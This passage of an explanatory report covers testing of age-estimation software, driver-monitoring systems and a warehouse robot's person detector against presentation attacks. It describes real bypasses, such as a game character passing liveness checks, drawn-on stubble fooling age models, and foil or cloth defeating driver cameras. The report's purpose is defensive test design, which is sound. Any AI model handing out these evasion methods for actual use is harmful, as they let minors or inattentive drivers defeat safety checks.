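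False alarms can also be more dangerous in cars and robots than in biometric systems. If a phone can't confirm that a face is live, it can stay locked and the owner can type in a PIN. A car that brakes hard for every doubtful object may be hit from behind, but one that ignores doubtful objects may run somebody over. Testers of cars and robots therefore need a safety limit on both kinds of error, whereas biometric testers can mostly treat false alarms as an inconvenience.

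Identity matching gives biometric systems some extra protection, because a mask must look alive and also match a particular face. Age checks and driver monitoring examine a face without identifying anyone, so they are useful for finding out which biometric testing rules depend on identity.

### Age checks

Software that estimates age from a selfie closely resembles face verification but has a different purpose. Tony Allen, whose certification scheme ran Australia's official trial of age checks, says age estimation is not technically biometrics, according to Biometric Update's *ACCS's Tony Allen breaks down Australia's age assurance technology trial*.

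In July 2025, people in Britain got past new age checks using a character from the video game *Death Stranding*. PC Gamer reports that the chat service Discord asked users to open and close their mouths to prove they were real, which the player could make the character do. The Express Tribune's *Players in UK are bypassing age verification using Death Stranding 2* adds that the trick also worked on Reddit, which used software from Persona, but not on Bluesky, which used Yoti's.

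This was a presentation attack with a face on a screen, one of the simplest kinds on FIDO's list. A bank would probably have stopped it at the next step, when it compared the face with the customer's stored one, because the character resembles only the actor who played him. An age check has no stored face to compare, so any face that looks live and adult is enough to pass. IAPAR, the accept rate for impostors, therefore has no direct counterpart, and the tester has to count the underage people who get in.

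Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial had tested Persona's software only weeks before, between April and June. Its *Age Estimation Test Report* (2025) records a pass against users who show an image instead of a live selfie, and another against users who try deepfake software or an AI-generated picture. The results table doesn't give the number of attempts for either attack, although the testers measured ordinary accuracy on 2,222 images. If they tried each attack once, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 95%.

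The Persona report and the stories about Reddit do not necessarily conflict. A character that moves on command is very different from a still picture, and Reddit may have used other settings. The report identifies the product only as the current version at the time of testing, so nobody can check whether Reddit used the same software. The trial's overall account, Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D* (2025), lists Persona's liveness detection as still in development, which is hard to reconcile with the two iBeta liveness certificates in the company's own entry.

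The accuracy results help in judging attacks because they show how many children pass without one. With the age limit set at 13, Persona's software accepted 45% of the 12-year-olds but only 14% of the 10-year-olds. If half of a group of 12-year-olds passed while wearing false moustaches, the moustaches might have had almost no effect. The trial set no safety margin above the limit. Real services can add one, but testers would still need to compare pass rates with and without the attack.

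Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, solved this by using each child's unaltered picture as the comparison. They drew stubble, lipstick, eye make-up or a moustache onto stored photographs of children and ran seven models on them, again with a limit of 13. Their measure is:

flip rate = (children rejected before the change and accepted after it) ÷ (children rejected before the change)

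| Change to the picture | Average flip rate | Highest flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stubble | 20.8% | 61.4% |
| Lipstick | 9.9% | 39.5% |
| Eye make-up | 4.8% | 22.4% |
| Moustache | 2.5% | 8.4% |

The averages cover all seven models on three collections of photographs. The most resistant model, LLaVA-1.6, never had a flip rate above 7.3%. The moustache was almost harmless, which suggests that the models respond to stubble specifically, not to any dark mark on a face. For one model, the moustache even raised the share of children correctly rejected, from 80% to 87% on one collection. But Sarridis and colleagues drew everything with software, and they tested published models instead of commercial age checks. No one yet knows how often a child with a marker pen would get past a real service.

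Liveness detection does not help against make-up worn to look older, such as drawn-on stubble. Chris Allgrove of Ingenium points out in Biometric Update's *Facial age estimation adoption puts pressure on ecosystem* that the wearer presents an attack and a live face at once. The Australian trial judged it "hard (but not entirely impossible)" to get through with a deepfake that alters a person's age. Its list of presentation attacks also includes printed photographs and recorded videos, but not make-up on a live face.

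A bad photograph may be enough to fool age-estimation software. At the same workshop, Christopher Gaul of the supplier Cognitec explained that the software tends to guess too high for young people, and that a poor picture pushes the estimate further towards the average. A teenager could blur the picture on purpose to seem older, or his lens could just be scratched. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the text of the 30107-3 standard, defines an attack by its goal of interfering with the system, so the same blurred picture could count towards either APCER or BPCER, depending on his intent. Testers can avoid guessing at motives by sorting the results by each person's true age.

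Standards for age checks may eventually settle such questions. The first part of ISO/IEC 27566 has been published, but Allgrove described the two parts on technical approaches and on analysis as still in draft. ISO/IEC's early draft of the second part has separate clauses for presentation attacks and vulnerability assessment, so it seems likely to distinguish measuring error rates from searching for weaknesses.

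### Driver monitoring

A driver monitoring system watches the driver's face, eyes or hands while the car steers itself, and warns him when he stops paying attention. The attacker is usually the driver, who wants the warnings to stop even though he is one of the people the system protects.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research group, tests these systems with simple equipment. Its *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) has testers cover the camera with black foil, or drape thin cloth over the driver's cap to hide his face. They do each of these once before switching the automation on and once after. If a car monitors the driver through the steering wheel, they also attach a five-pound weight to the wheel in place of his hands.

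In the foil and cloth tests, the driver keeps his eyes on the road and both hands on the wheel, except when he covers the camera or his face. He is paying attention, so the tests measure only how the car responds to losing its view of him. The testers record whether the automation stays on for ten seconds without a warning. InsuranceNewsNet's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that the automation should not switch on at all under such conditions.

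BMW's system did not react to a covered lens or face, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*. PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024) notes that two Ford systems did well at sending alerts in the same tests. CollisionWeek (2024) reports that of the first 14 systems tested, one was rated acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. These grades are used instead of a pass mark, but they also cover emergency procedures and other design features, as IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* explains. A poor grade therefore doesn't by itself mean that a system is easy to fool.

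Covering a phone's camera doesn't help a thief, because the phone stays locked. Biometric testers can therefore record a missing response to an attack without counting it as an error. In a car, a missing response can leave the automation running with nothing monitoring the driver, so the tester has to count it as a failure.

| Biometric rule | Age checks | Driver monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Test one exact version at a fixed threshold | carries over | carries over |
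| Report each species separately and look at the worst | carries over | carries over |
| The artefact must match a stored face | no stored face exists | no stored face exists |
| A live face is evidence of honest use | fails, because of make-up | fails, because an inattentive driver is alive too |
| A missing response is safe | carries over if the service then refuses entry | fails if the automation stays on |

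The IIHS runs each test only three times, so it could easily miss occasional failures. The equipment list is also public, so a car maker could pass the foil test by checking for a black image. The list includes a steering weight that imitates hands, but nothing that imitates an attentive face. A picture of open eyes would be a separate species of attack instrument and would need its own test.

### A test plan for a warehouse robot

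Suppose a warehouse robot carries pallets at 1.5 metres per second and has to stop for people. A learned detector checks the camera image for people, and the robot brakes when a person is detected in its path. The testers first fix the configuration to be tested, including the camera, software version, threshold, speed and load.

A hiding attack is any change to a person or scene, or any light aimed at the camera, that keeps the robot from stopping for somebody in its path. The robot fails if it is still moving when it comes within one metre of the person. An appearing attack makes the robot stop for an object or light that no human would take for a person, and the robot fails if it stops in a clear aisle. Both definitions depend on what the robot does, for the same reason that tests on cars count whole drives.

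The testers use a dummy, since nobody should stand in front of a robot that may not stop. They need to check beforehand that the detector finds the dummy about as easily as it finds real people standing behind a barrier. A dummy that is harder to detect will make the robot look worse than it is, and one that is easier to detect will make it look better.

The testers choose six species, perhaps four for hiding, such as printed jackets and carried boards, and two for appearing, such as patterned boxes. They test each species in four conditions, which are bright light, a dim aisle, low sun through the loading door and a partly blocked view. This makes 24 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate for one combination is below 5%, they need 59 independent trials without a failure, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. All 24 combinations therefore need 24 × 59 = 1,416 trials.

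The trials also have to be reasonably independent, so the testers should use many copies of each printed jacket, and change the dummy's position and restart the robot between runs. In similar IIHS tests of cars, the driver gets out, locks the car, gets back in and restarts it after nearly every run.

This plan is hard for the supplier to pass. A robot that failed in 1% of trials would get through one combination about 55% of the time, but would have almost no chance of getting through all 24. It would need a true failure rate of about 0.05% to have an even chance of passing them all. The testers can make the plan less strict by allowing one failure in 93 trials, which supports the same claim. They must choose the rule in advance, because starting with 59 trials and adding more only after a failure gives the robot a second chance to pass and lowers the confidence below 95%.

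They can also decide that needless stops matter less than collisions. A 10% limit for the two appearing species requires only 29 trials per combination, which cuts the total from 1,416 to 1,176. That may be sensible in a quiet warehouse, but not where a sudden stop could throw a pallet onto somebody.

### Control trials with harmless patterns

The robot may miss people even when nobody attacks it, so the plan needs trials with the dummy in plain clothes. The plan also needs a harmless version of each attack. For a printed jacket, the testers can cut the pattern into squares and shuffle them, which keeps the colours, contrast and ink but destroys the design. For a light aimed at the camera, they can use an ordinary work lamp in the same place.

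Suppose the robot fails to stop for the printed jacket in 24 of 236 trials, or 10%. The result could mean several things:

| Shuffled jacket | Plain clothes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 80 (1%) | 2 of 236 (1%) | the attacker's design works |
| 8 of 80 (10%) | 2 of 236 (1%) | any bold print makes people harder to detect |
| 8 of 80 (10%) | 24 of 236 (10%) | the robot often misses people anyway |

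The robot fails the test in all three cases, but the remedy differs. In the second case, a filter for attack patterns would help little, and the supplier should train the detector on more people in printed clothing. The third case is the most serious, because the robot is unsafe even without an attacker.

The harmless version must not contain a weaker form of the attack. In the RedPhys tests, Lou and colleagues compared their attacks with simply blending in a second picture, which showed what the attacker wanted the model to see. Six optimised attacks beat the simple blend. The comparison was therefore a good test of whether optimising an attack was worth the effort, but it could not show how the models handle meaningless clutter.

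The testers can run fewer control trials than attack trials, because the controls are used to explain failures, not to prove a limit. Twenty for each combination of species and condition gives 80 per species across the four conditions. The testers should mix the control and attack trials in random order. If they ran all the controls in the morning and all the attacks in the afternoon, a change in the sunlight could look like a successful attack.

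### Time for adaptive search

| Part of the plan | Trials | Hours, at five minutes per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Six species in four conditions, 59 each | 1,416 | 118 |
| Harmless version of each species, 20 per condition | 480 | 40 |
| Dummy in plain clothes, 59 per condition | 236 | 20 |
| Adaptive search | no fixed number | 60 |

The total is 238 hours, or about 30 working days, and the search takes a quarter of it. The testers should have access to the software for the search if the supplier allows it.

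Averaging the results of the search with those of the fixed trials would be a mistake. If the team tries 190 designs without success, finds one that works, and repeats it ten times with the same result, the robot has failed in 11 of 201 runs. Adding 1,416 fixed trials without a failure brings the overall failure rate down to 0.7%, even though the team has found a design that defeated the robot every time it was used. Trying more unsuccessful designs would lower the rate further without making the robot any safer.

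The fixed trials estimate a rate because the testers decided beforehand what to try and how often. In a search, each run depends on the last, so the share of successes mostly reflects how the team used its time. The report should list a successful design separately. The team stops changing the design, makes fresh copies and runs new trials in all four conditions. The team leaves out the runs that led to the discovery, because it chose the design based on their success. Scoring the design's attack potential, as laboratories do for injected video, would help the warehouse owner judge whether a disgruntled worker could repeat the attack.

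### Species that nobody has tested

Even a perfect result would cover only the six species tested. A seventh could defeat the robot every time, and more trials with the first six would not reveal this.

The six species cannot be treated as a random sample in the way trials can, because testers choose species they have heard of and know how to make. Even if the six were a random draw from everything attackers might use, and the robot resisted all of them, the 95% upper bound on the share of species that defeat it would be 39%. Getting that bound below 5% would take 59 species, and 13,924 trials at 59 per combination.

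ISO/IEC suggests testing only with artefacts of the best possible quality. This takes fewer trials and gives a guaranteed minimum detection rate for the artefact species tested, however skilfully an attacker makes them, but the guarantee doesn't extend to unfamiliar attacks.

Holding some species back from the developer is more informative. The developer might learn about four of the six before the test, but not the other two. If the robot never fails on the four but fails in 15% of trials on the other two, its defences probably depend on having seen an attack before. This matters because developers can easily improve results on known attacks. Sarridis and colleagues found that adding a small number of altered faces to the training pictures made age estimates more robust. This is worth doing, but it could also inflate the results of a test that used the same alterations. Two held-back species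 are a small sample, however, and they stop being secret once the developer learns the results.

Shared tests would spread the work of finding new attack species among suppliers. The Australian trial describes Project DefAI, a British and Swiss collaboration that is developing repeatable tests of age checks against deepfakes and injected video. A similar project for warehouse robots could take every design that the search found to fool one robot and add it to the fixed trials for the next. The list would always lag behind the newest attack, but each supplier's robot would be tested against the designs that had fooled the others.

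The warehouse owner can also reduce the harm from an unforeseen attack. A pressure-sensitive bumper that cuts the motor on contact doesn't depend on recognising a person, so a printed jacket can't fool it. It protects people only if the robot moves too slowly to injure them on contact, which would mean moving fewer pallets per hour.
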